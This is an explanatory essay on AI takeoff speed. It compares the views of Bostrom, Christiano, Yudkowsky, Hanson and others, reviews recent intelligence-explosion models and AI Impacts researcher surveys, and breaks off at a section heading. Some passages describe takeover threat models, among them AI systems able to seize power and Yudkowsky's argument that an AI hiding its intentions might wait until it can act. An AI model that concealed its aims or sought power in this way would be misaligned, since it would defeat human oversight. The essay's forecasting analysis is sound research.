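# Have AI researchers moved toward expecting a slow takeoff, and does publication bias distort the picture?

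## Takeoff speed and the claim that researchers now expect it to be slow

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have disagreed since at least 2008 about how long that period would last and how abruptly it would begin, and much of their planning depends on the answer. In a slow takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, people could test systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board before the strongest systems arrived, although the outcome would still depend on the usual messy competition among states and companies. A fast takeoff would give little warning. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) argues that if takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious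 than it does already, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the work of preventing it. If takeoff is slow, he argues, many of the same problems will appear first in weaker systems that don't threaten anyone's survival.

Since about 2018, people in the field have often said that researchers now expect a slow takeoff. One version of the claim, and an early objection to it, appeared in a November 2019 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. A pseudonymous user had criticised the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours for steering its readers towards AI safety. The user said that most researchers seemed to be moving away from a fast takeoff view and towards a softer one, in which the effects of AI are "highly distributed". The user thought the softer view made it much harder to see how a lot of safety work would help, and complained that the leading organisations had nevertheless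 become more confident in the cause.

A commenter doubted that researchers now expect a slow takeoff, replying that their estimates of takeoff speed vary a great deal, so particular write-ups that lean one way are weak evidence of how the estimates are distributed. The commenter also thought that at least some researchers who lean towards short timelines (an early arrival of advanced AI) and a discontinuous takeoff are less likely to discuss their estimates in public. The commenter reported having had very little one-on-one contact with established AI safety researchers, and when they added a list of possible reasons for silence on 18 November, they called it intuition and wild speculation.

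Nobody in the thread counted the researchers on either side. The two writers also meant slightly different things. The critic of 80,000 Hours used "softer takeoff" to mean that many actors would share in AI's effects, whereas the commenter meant sudden jumps and early dates. A researcher could expect many companies to make a sudden jump in AI ability at about the same time, and it is unclear which side that view would support.

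### Duration, jumps and leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of takeoff speed by duration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines takeoff as the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

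The scheme needs a start point and an end point, and both are hard to define. AI systems overtake people at different tasks at different times, so no single date marks human level. "Superintelligence" can mean a mind that outdoes any individual person or one that outdoes all of humanity combined, and the same events might count as a moderate takeoff under one definition and a slow one under the other. The unit of time matters too. Someone who expects the economy to double every few months might say that a one-year takeoff is short in calendar time but long in economic doublings, with plenty of time for testing and correction if institutions can also speed up.

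Whether progress jumps is a separate question from how long it takes. Progress is continuous if it stays close to its earlier trend, and discontinuous if it leaps many years ahead of that trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is largely an attempt to distinguish a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous, since people often confuse the two. For example, an ability that doubles every month on a steady curve grows about four-thousandfold in a year without any jump.

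People also use "fast" for a takeoff in which one project gets far ahead of everyone else. In the extreme case, the project gains what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. A participant in one discussion of the terminology suggested that this is what most people care about underneath, because many of their reasons for caring about takeoff speed concern whether power ends up with one company or country or spreads across many. That seems to describe the worry correctly, but a fast takeoff would not necessarily concentrate power, since rivals could all move quickly together. A single project with heavy investment could also pull ahead gradually over years.

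### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave "slow takeoff" a different meaning in a February 2018 essay. He thought the real disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expected a slow takeoff, in which weaker AI systems have already transformed the world by then. As he understood them, believers in a fast takeoff expect the decisive rise in ability to come quickly, before weaker AI has had much effect on the world.

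To make this checkable, he proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At roughly its recent growth rate of 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so either event would be far outside modern experience.

An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 10, 15, 22 and then 30 percent in four successive years reaches 201, which completes a four-year doubling. If it then grows by 45, 70 and 100 percent, the last of those years is its first one-year doubling, and it passes the test with two years to spare. An economy that grows at 3 percent for six years, from 100 to 119, and then by 110 percent in the seventh, to 251, fails because no four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling. The two intervals must not overlap. Any four-year period that includes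 the seventh year also shows a doubling, so a test that allowed overlap would pass every economy.

A third case shows the weakness of the threshold. Growth rises from 3 percent to 5, 10, 15 and 25 percent before the first one-year doubling. Output has grown by 66 percent in four years, which no government could overlook, yet the economy still does not meet the definition of a slow takeoff. Thomas Larsen makes this sort of complaint in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*: the definition is arbitrary, and he does not see why worlds that meet it deserve separate treatment from worlds that do not. He also thinks the phrase lets people bring in other beliefs without stating them, for instance that in a slow takeoff the public has woken up, or that AI is much easier to make safe. The second objection seems to me more serious for anyone reading opinion data, because a numerical threshold is arbitrary only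 for cases near it, while unstated beliefs make any answer that relies on them hard to interpret.

Christiano's test also ties takeoff to the economy, which some people regard as a mistake. One participant in the discussion under *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* preferred to measure the time between levels of ability, such as the gap between AI that triples the pace of research and AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. That participant did not expect world output to grow by even 25 percent a year before AI was far beyond human level, if timelines are short and AI systems improve mainly by rewriting software. Such a world could fail the test even if ability rose smoothly, because output might not have doubled over any four-year period before growth became explosive.

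The online textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, defines slow takeoff differently again, as growth at a steady but manageable rate, perhaps with output rising by 10 to 30 percent a year before it accelerates further. Its chief benefit, according to the textbook, is time to adapt. The four-year doubling in Christiano's condition requires growth of about 19 percent a year. An economy growing at 10 percent a year would expand by only 46 percent in four years and would not meet that condition, while one growing at 30 percent would meet it easily. CeSIA calls slow takeoff manageable, but Christiano expected it to take only a few years, in a world changing so quickly that people could easily fail to cope unless they had prepared.

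### Where four well-known views differ

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page, compares several positions. The four covered below are those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Christiano; the economist Robin Hanson; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, which causes progress to accelerate rapidly.

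| | Does weaker AI change the world first? | Intelligence explosion? | Does one project suddenly leap past all others? | Can one project get far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano, the usual representatives of fast and slow takeoff, both expect an intelligence explosion. Christiano has called one "very likely" and has said he accepts the central thesis of Yudkowsky's main paper on the subject. People who take "slow takeoff" to mean that humans will always control the pace of AI progress therefore misunderstand what the two disagree about.

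The entries for Hanson and Kokotajlo are less certain. The question mark is the wiki's own, and Hanson has said he never disputed that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how fast one AI system could grow relative to the rest of the world. Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind, so a single row simplifies his view. The combination in his row, a commanding lead without a sudden leap, also seemed unstable to the compiler, because a project that far ahead could probably produce a leap soon afterwards. Even with these doubts, the row is a useful warning that someone listed as expecting a slow takeoff may still expect AI to advance quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says the team's public image as the people who think AI will be fast is nearly right, and it forecasts a loop of self-improvement within two to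 ten years. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, would still fall on the slow side of Christiano's distinction by the wiki's account.

### Why "slow" does not mean "late"

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability. Takeoff speed is how fast things change around that point, so a slow takeoff can begin as soon as next year. For a given arrival date of the strongest systems, a slow takeoff brings AI's large effects forward, because more of them have to happen before that date.

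*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* says its writer had long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time, and blames the confusion partly on Christiano's having expected both longer timelines and smoother progress. The writer's weak guess was that a smooth takeoff would take less calendar time, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. This is plausible only as a tendency, because a breakthrough next year would be both sharp and early.

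Takeoff could also come late and be brief, even if progress is smooth. Suppose that enlarging AI systems is enough to reach superintelligence, and that training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴ computing operations, while training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³. Both figures may be out of reach for a long time. But once developers reach the smaller one, they need only about three times as much computing power to reach the larger, so superintelligence might come just a year later.

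People who expect a slow takeoff tend to have longer timelines, or at least did in 2021, when critics complained that it was misleading to advertise slow takeoff as faster progress. The word "slow" has probably also attracted people who wanted a less alarming position. One participant in the terminology dispute remembered being told that Christiano's "slow" view was the sensible alternative to Yudkowsky's science fiction, and replying that it resembled the industrial revolution run a hundred times faster, with 150 years squeezed into a year and a half. Another participant corrected the figure, saying Christiano had historically expected something more like five to ten years. On either figure, people who adopt the term because it sounds moderate don't share Christiano's forecast.

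The proposed replacement terms also have problems. "Smooth" and "soft" can still sound as if ordinary people would have time to adjust. "Continuous" describes the shape of the curve but not how long takeoff lasts. Several people in the discussion would rather drop the paired labels and state the number of months or years between two events, such as senior officials grasping what is coming and AI systems becoming able to seize power.

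### What a claim of a shift has to specify

"Most researchers" could mean a few hundred people who work on AI safety, the thousands who publish on machine learning, or the staff of the companies that build the largest systems. These groups may have started with different expectations. When Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, he thought much of the safety community expected a fast one. Many sceptics outside that community expect no takeoff at all. They think automating research might speed it up modestly or only keep it from slowing down. A survey that offered only "fast" and "slow" would probably count those sceptics under "slow", alongside people who expect the economy to double in a year.

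Measuring a change in researchers' views requires asking the same question both times, and the existing claims address different questions. The forum critic of 2019 described a move towards distributed effects. Another writer, arguing that safety researchers had become more optimistic, had the impression that more people accepted continuous takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* examines how arguments for AI as an existential risk have changed, and finds a loss of confidence on a specific point where some observers had seen a total change of assumptions. These claims could all be true, but they would not establish that more people now pass Christiano's test. Some researchers may also have changed only the label they use. Christiano's slow takeoff includes a rapid transformation of society, which people used to associate with the fast view, so a researcher who read his essay in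 2018 could have switched from "fast" to "slow" without changing any forecasts.

The dates also matter. A shift between Bostrom's 2014 book and the November 2019 forum post would be different from one between 2018 and 2026. If someone changed their mind after watching language models improve in the 2020s, that is not evidence for what the critic saw in 2019.

Some individuals did change their minds. One reader of Christiano's essay reported moving towards continuous takeoff, persuaded mainly by its discussion of chimpanzees and humans. Another moved away from it, because this reader already knew Christiano's position and had expected better arguments from an essay that took so much effort. A later reviewer credited the essay with shifting many people's opinions significantly. These reports come from people engaged enough to comment, so they don't show what proportion of the field changed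 its mind. The average view can also change without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers hold different opinions from the people already in the field.

Even a claim that specified all of this would depend on which opinions people see. A selection effect occurs when what people observe differs from what exists because some cases are more likely to be observed than others. Publication bias is the selection effect that occurs when a work's conclusion affects whether anyone writes, submits or accepts it.

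The 2019 thread also contained a clear case of selection that did not depend on anyone staying silent. The critic of 80,000 Hours had cited interviews in which leading safety researchers expected AI to be safe by default. One of those researchers replied that the interviewers, a research group called AI Impacts, had sought out people with that opinion and would have found pessimists if they had looked for them. The commenter's suspicion about takeoff was broader than publication bias, since it covered researchers who never share their estimates publicly as well as those who leave a paper unwritten. It also bears more directly on how many researchers expect a fast takeoff than on whether that number has fallen. If those researchers were equally reluctant to speak in 2014 and in 2019, they would be undercounted in both years, and their reluctance could not by itself create the appearance of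 a decline.

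## Reading the published arguments, 2008 to 2026

### Where the record starts

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated takeoff on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could rewrite itself to go from unimpressive to unstoppable very quickly, and thought this could happen inside one small project. Hanson argued that economic growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and that machine intelligence might speed it up again, until the world economy doubled every few weeks or months. But he expected the gains to spread across many firms trading with one another, because he thought useful ability came mostly from a large stock of knowledge and only rarely from a single deep insight.

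Hanson was already arguing for the slow view in 2008, and even then he expected extremely fast change. Astral Codex Ten describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on that side of the argument, and Christiano's 2018 essay as partly a return to Hanson's old points.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought takeoff would probably be fast and explosive. He wrote that a system improves at a rate equal to the optimisation power applied to it (the amount and quality of the effort to improve it) divided by its recalcitrance (how strongly it resists improvement). Once the system supplies most of that effort itself, each gain helps produce the next, and the process accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. The formula doesn't require a sudden jump, though, and he would count a smooth rise to superintelligence over two days as fast.

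In the same year Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, remarked that the safety community had "sensibly focused on work addressing fast takeoff scenarios". Their reasoning was about where work would be most useful, not about which kind of takeoff people expected. Like Shlegeris later, they thought early work would matter most in a fast takeoff. In a slow one, they reasoned, society might eventually do hundreds of times as much safety work as it had done before.

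Suppose a researcher gives fast takeoff a 20 percent chance, but thinks a month of work now is worth 100 times as much if takeoff is fast as if it is slow. The fast case then contributes 25 times as much to the expected value of that month (0.2 × 100 against 0.8 × 1), and the researcher should work on little else. The literature of 2014 could therefore have focused on fast takeoff even if most of its authors thought a slow one more likely. If so, some of the later shift was in what researchers chose to write about rather than in what they expected. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave no probability for either case. They called a takeoff fast if it took days, weeks or months and slow if it took years or decades, so a three-year takeoff was slow by their definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

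### The case against a jump, 2018 to 2020

People who say that opinion has shifted usually cite a handful of works, two of which appeared a day apart in February 2018. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. The slightly worse AI would still transform the world, affecting growth and military strength almost as much, so large effects should come before the most powerful systems. He guessed that years, rather than months or decades, would separate AI able to push economic growth to around 50 percent a year from AI able to push it to 100 percent.

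Chimpanzees are the obvious counterexample. They are close relatives of humans, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, and that technological ability changed abruptly as a by-product of selection for other things. He argued that developers who aim directly at usefulness should see it rise more steadily. One reader then objected that people of average intelligence have brains roughly the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's but are far worse at inventing technology. Christiano replied that his answer still applied but was a bit weaker in this case, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical skill in humans than in chimpanzees.

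He made the best-known argument for slow takeoff, but he was never certain of its conclusion. In a later exchange he gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff, in which output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling. He gave 10 to 20 percent to the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky expects.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) took a more statistical approach. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. The group found that, on measures people care about, single advances equal to more than about ten years of earlier progress were rare, with around five verified cases and several other likely ones. It then looked for reasons to think AGI would be an exception.

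One proposed reason to expect a large jump is that intelligence might rest on a single simple idea, which somebody will find in one step. AI Impacts replied that people have found many simple and valuable ideas, yet large jumps have remained rare. Another proposed reason is that developers who have built one AGI can copy it cheaply onto many machines. AI Impacts compared this with a new audio player, which also spreads at almost no cost but only replaces a slightly inferior player on each machine. That reply assumes the slightly inferior version already exists. AI Impacts accepted this, saying that copying could amplify a jump with some other cause but probably couldn't create one.

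The base rate also leaves out measures that start from zero, where any first step would count as infinitely many years of progress. Some people expect AGI to be new in this sense. AI Impacts thought an important new ability would also show up on some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, but it called the whole topic an open question.

AI Impacts' treatment of the intelligence explosion matters more for later work. The group pointed out that a loop in which each improvement makes the next a little faster is not strictly a discontinuity, although it could look very much like one to people living through it. It was not persuaded by the argument, because positive feedback loops are common and seldom grow strong enough to dominate anything. It also named evidence that would make the argument strong, including quantitative models that suggested very fast growth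 in intelligence, and other researchers later built such models.

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed that advanced AI would arrive as a growing collection of services, each built for a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. Together, these services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence without being a single agent with its own goals. Drexler was arguing against the idea of a lone self-improving mind, but he accepted that automated research could speed up AI development, possibly a great deal. He expected progress to be distributed, but it isn't clear that he expected a slow takeoff.

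In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, also from 2019, Tom Adamczewski wrote that *Superintelligence* had argued that the danger comes from AI with the wrong goals, that AI's abilities would jump sharply, and that existential catastrophe was likely as a result. Christiano and Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, had dropped the claim of a sharp jump but kept the concern about goals. Other writers had moved to different dangers, such as misuse, war between great powers, and the erosion of values through competition. Adamczewski added that it was often unclear which argument motivated which people in the field, and he asked them to say.

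*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a similar shift away from a very fast intelligence explosion inside a single "seed AI". Both accounts describe changes in arguments, and a writer can drop a premise without rejecting it. A case for AI risk that doesn't depend on a jump in progress will convince more readers, so even an author who expects a jump has a good reason to leave it out.

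Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Drexler's, made the most sustained criticism of the older arguments in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought they assumed that the world would look fairly normal until one very capable system appeared, and that nobody had defended this assumption in enough detail. He also objected to thought experiments in which a system's abilities and goals seem to come from separate sources. Developers shape both through the same training, so they could notice bad goals while the system is still weak, provided that ability grows gradually. Garfinkel did not conclude that the risk was low. Doubting an argument for a jump is also different from forecasting a smooth takeoff, and neither he nor Adamczewski proposed a number of years for takeoff.

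### Yudkowsky's replies in 2021

The fullest reply to Christiano's essay came three and a half years later. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, asked Yudkowsky to respond, and Yudkowsky typed comments as he read the essay. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) consists of those comments and the conversation that followed.

Yudkowsky first objected to Christiano's description of his view. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, growth accelerates from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until everyone suddenly died, with no year of 3,000 percent growth. He was willing to argue against a four-year doubling before the end, and thought several independent reasons each ruled it out.

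His main objection was that even if a slightly worse system came first, its effects weren't necessarily only slightly smaller. A precursor can have most of the technology and almost none of the effect. An hour before physicists built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, they had a pile of uranium and graphite that fell just short and powered nothing. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. No company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has a tenth of Amazon's value.

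He gave reasons why AI might behave the same way. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of its intentions has strong reason to wait, while one that can hide all of them can act, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour. Regulation also holds back useful systems. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would change little. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until an AI could bypass the institutions that keep it there.

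Yudkowsky agreed that evolution and engineering aim at different things, but he still counted the chimpanzee comparison as evidence. He argued that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so if a few additions turned a chimpanzee-like animal into one that could master nuclear physics, then small design changes can sometimes produce very general ability, and AI developers might come across such a change. He conceded that systems such as GPT-3, a 2020 language model, were following Christiano's path a little more closely than evolution did, by acquiring broad but shallow generality.

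Christiano was not persuaded by the example of startups. He said that small companies making sudden, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal account for a tiny share of all such progress, and that in a big industry many people have already looked for the easy ideas. He also said that, contrary to a common reading of his view, his prediction that performance would grow fairly predictably did not mean that AI was safe or even that danger would build up gradually.

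Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's inference can fail, but not how often, which AI Impacts tried to estimate with its base rate. He picked the examples because they were striking. The argument about bureaucracy is harder to answer, but it concerns adoption, and so adds another reason takeoff could fail Christiano's output test without any jump in ability.

Christiano proposed judging the two views over time by how much impact weak AI has. Yudkowsky expects very little, so the more impact it has, the more it supports Christiano's view. That seems fair, but Yudkowsky's expectation was about whether output would double over four years, and a large industry can grow long before output doubles that fast.

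### From jumps to feedback loops, 2023 to 2026

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson replaced argument by analogy with a model based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. He assumed that some amount of compute, very large and very uncertain, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. He then estimated how long developers would need to get from AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, with AI taking over more of the research along the way. His central estimate was about three years, and he expected significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

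He was quite uncertain about how long takeoff would last. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about 10 percent to a takeoff of under three months, 25 percent to under a year, 50 percent to under three years and 80 percent to under ten. He expected developers to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so counting from the point when AI could do 20 percent of AI research made takeoff longer and lowered the chance of finishing within a year from about 25 percent to about 10. Continuity is an assumption of the model rather than a finding, because the model treats ability as rising smoothly with compute.

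In 2025, the year the scenario *AI 2027* was published, Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson had joined, took up the narrower question of whether AI that improves its own software could cause an explosion even if the supply of chips stood still. Daniel Eth and Davidson set out the conditions for one. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated a chance of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. The process speeds up through many small improvements, so it is the kind of loop that AI Impacts had declined to call a discontinuity.

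Ord (2026), who also wrote about the safety community's focus in 2014, examined the mathematics behind such models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The usual equation makes the rate of improvement proportional to ability raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is even slightly greater, ability becomes infinite on a definite date. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but the equation suggests that any growth faster than exponential leads to such a blow-up.

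Ord argues that AI systems helping to design their successors need not make ability infinite in a finite time, because improvement comes in rounds. An AI system has to help design its successor, and developers have to train that successor before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If generation times can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however large the gains are. Ability can become infinite only if generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. For example, rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would all fit within four years.

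Ord thinks the time needed to develop each new generation of AI will reach a minimum. He finds it plausible that takeoff would then go through phases: exponential growth at the pace of human research, a period of acceleration as AI shortens the time between generations, much faster exponential growth once that time reaches its minimum, and finally a plateau. He still sees cause for concern, because even progress at ten times today's speed would fit a decade of advances into each year, and larger gains in each new model would deprive society of the chance to learn from systems of intermediate strength.

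A month later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brought the subject to a wider audience. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and both Davidson and Eth. They define an intelligence explosion as a speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less, and say preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

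Chan and colleagues' main calculation concerns the returns to research effort, which they call r. Each improvement in AI software enlarges the automated workforce, but further improvements also get harder to find. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than offsets the added difficulty, and progress accelerates. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three branches of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. When these are averaged, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the previous one. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

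Nine doublings at a constant 4.5 months each would take about 40 months, so the modelled explosion compresses a little over three years of progress into a year and a half. The tenth doubling would take about twelve days, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into the two months after the ninth. Ord's objection applies here, because a training run for a leading system can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues accept that long training runs could slow an explosion and that equations of this kind break down at the extreme. They suggest that developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but say it's unclear how far this could go.

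The estimates of r are also weak. In two of the three branches, the 90 percent interval extends below 1, where progress fades instead of accelerating. Ho and Whitfill used data from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the apparent software gains may have depended on more chips, which would make the true r lower than estimated. Gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which most estimates leave out, would make it higher. The tenfold figure therefore depends on r staying near its central value and on nothing else slowing progress. Still, this is the type of quantitative model AI Impacts asked for in 2018, and its central result counts against the group's earlier scepticism about feedback loops.

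### Did the record move towards continuity and brevity at once?

| Work | Duration | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Very short | Expects one, inside a single project |
| Hanson (2008) | Output eventually doubles in weeks or months | Expects no single project to leap ahead |
| Bostrom (2014) | Probably explosive | Possible but not required |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) | No forecast | No forecast |
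| Christiano (2018) | A few years | Thinks one unlikely |
| AI Impacts (2018) | No forecast | Sees no good reason to expect a large one |
| Drexler (2019) | No figure; could be rapid | Expects no leap by a lone system |
| Davidson for Open Philanthropy (2023) | About three years from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks | Largely assumes none |
| Forethought (2025) | Probably over three years of progress in under one | Needs none |
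| Ord (2026) | No forecast; doubts that rounds can shrink indefinitely | Many steps, possibly large |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | Tenfold pace after about 1.5 years, if r holds | Expects acceleration, not a single leap |

The published arguments have moved fairly clearly towards continuity. In 2008 and 2014, the central scenario was a single project that suddenly leaves everyone behind. By 2026, the main papers were about loops of gradual improvement. Some of this shift came from argument and some from a change of method. Economists' growth equations produce smooth curves by construction, so researchers who adopted them were assuming continuity from the start.

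It is less clear that researchers came to expect a shorter takeoff. Christiano's estimate of a few years was longer than the hours or days in Bostrom's fast category, and estimates then fell again with the software models of 2025 and 2026. But these estimates measure from different starting points. Davidson began with AI that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, while Chan and colleagues begin once AI does all the research needed to build its successors. The second interval starts later, so it should be shorter even if both expect the same events. It also ends when progress reaches a tenfold pace, which isn't the same as superintelligence.

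The fast and slow camps were never as far apart on duration as their labels suggest. In 2018 one defender of the fast view said Yudkowsky's institute believed that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its development. The same person thought the disagreement with Christiano was mainly about whether a nearly equivalent system would exist before AGI, and had little to do with whether takeoff would last months or years.

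On that point, the recent papers support slow takeoff less than their smooth curves suggest. Chan and colleagues say AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is digital, easy to measure and very valuable to AI companies. Ability could then rise a long way inside a few companies before the wider economy changed much. Progress would be continuous, but takeoff would be fast in the sense that matters for preparation, because there would be little large-scale effect beforehand. They don't predict this, and they also cite an estimate that AI companies are deploying more capital, relative to the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, which is already a large effect.

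### People who say they changed their minds

Buck Shlegeris gives the most informative account of moving towards the slow view. He wrote in 2022 that he had been mostly persuaded of slow takeoff some time earlier but had kept assuming a fast one when he thought about research, and that this had caused misunderstandings with colleagues. If others did the same, a survey of researchers' beliefs would show more support for slow takeoff than their research plans from the same year. Commenters also reported changing their minds, such as the readers of Christiano's essay who moved in opposite directions. One person who replied to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* had come to think slow takeoff was more likely after studying AI risk more closely that year.

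Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, moved against the supposed trend toward expecting a slow takeoff. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that many people considered short timelines combined with a slow takeoff the safest path. This was a view about safety, though like Cotton-Barratt and Ord's remark, it is easily mistaken for a forecast. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2025, he wrote that he found a fast takeoff more plausible than he had a couple of years before. He didn't define the term, and the head of an AI company has commercial reasons to talk about rapid progress, but this remains the most prominent reversal on record.

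Hinton's widely reported change of mind in 2023 doesn't belong on either list because it was about timelines. He stopped thinking that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. His name on the 2026 paper shows that he takes an intelligence explosion seriously, but not whether he would have rejected the idea in 2018.

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who argued about takeoff at greater length than almost anyone, both ended their 2021 exchange roughly where they began.

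### What influential texts can show about a population

A reading list can show when an argument was published and whether anyone answered it. We can also use it to disprove claims that nobody held a view. For example, Hanson's posts show that gradualism was not new in 2018. Christiano, its leading advocate, had not ruled out a fast takeoff, since he gave it a 30 percent chance.

Counting authors is much less useful, because so few people wrote these works. Davidson wrote the 2023 report and helped to write the Forethought papers and the 2026 paper, and Ord thanks him for discussions. Eth worked on two of the same projects. Several works that seem to be independent support for smooth but rapid progress therefore come from one small group. The 22 people who signed the 2026 paper are a broader group, but they endorsed the claim that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent attention, which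 someone who thought it had a one-in-ten chance could sign.

Such lists are also skewed because commentators cite works that seem to illustrate a shift and overlook works that repeated an old opinion. Adamczewski's essay adds little independent evidence, since he too was reading prominent texts, including Christiano's. After 2014, the published arguments for a fast takeoff come mostly from Yudkowsky, who replied when somebody asked him to. The absence of other rebuttals could mean that few people were able to write one or that many chose not to.

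The most direct evidence of what researchers in general believe comes from passing remarks, such as Christiano's in 2018 that many people in the safety community disagreed with him. No comparable remark from 2026 indicates how many still do.

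## Reading the repeated surveys of machine-learning researchers

Anonymous surveys let researchers say they expect a fast takeoff even if they don't want to argue for it in public. They therefore avoid the main difficulty with counting published authors, and they reach thousands of people who will never write about takeoff. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Only the 2016 survey came before Christiano's essay, so the series offers a rough before-and-after comparison.

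AI Impacts sent its surveys to authors at leading machine-learning venues, whereas the 2019 forum exchange was about AI safety researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, only about 10 percent of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

### The four waves

| Fieldwork | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation of labour by |
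|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 2,052, of which AI Impacts analysed 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

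In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its survey beyond NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences, to include three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour applies the same standard to occupations. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

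In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) calculated the dates from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each respondent. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent. The 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, added the 2022 results.

AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 wave until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its main figures. Respondents answered before *AI 2027* and the Forethought papers came out, so even the newest wave does not measure how researchers reacted to them.

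### What the surveys asked about takeoff

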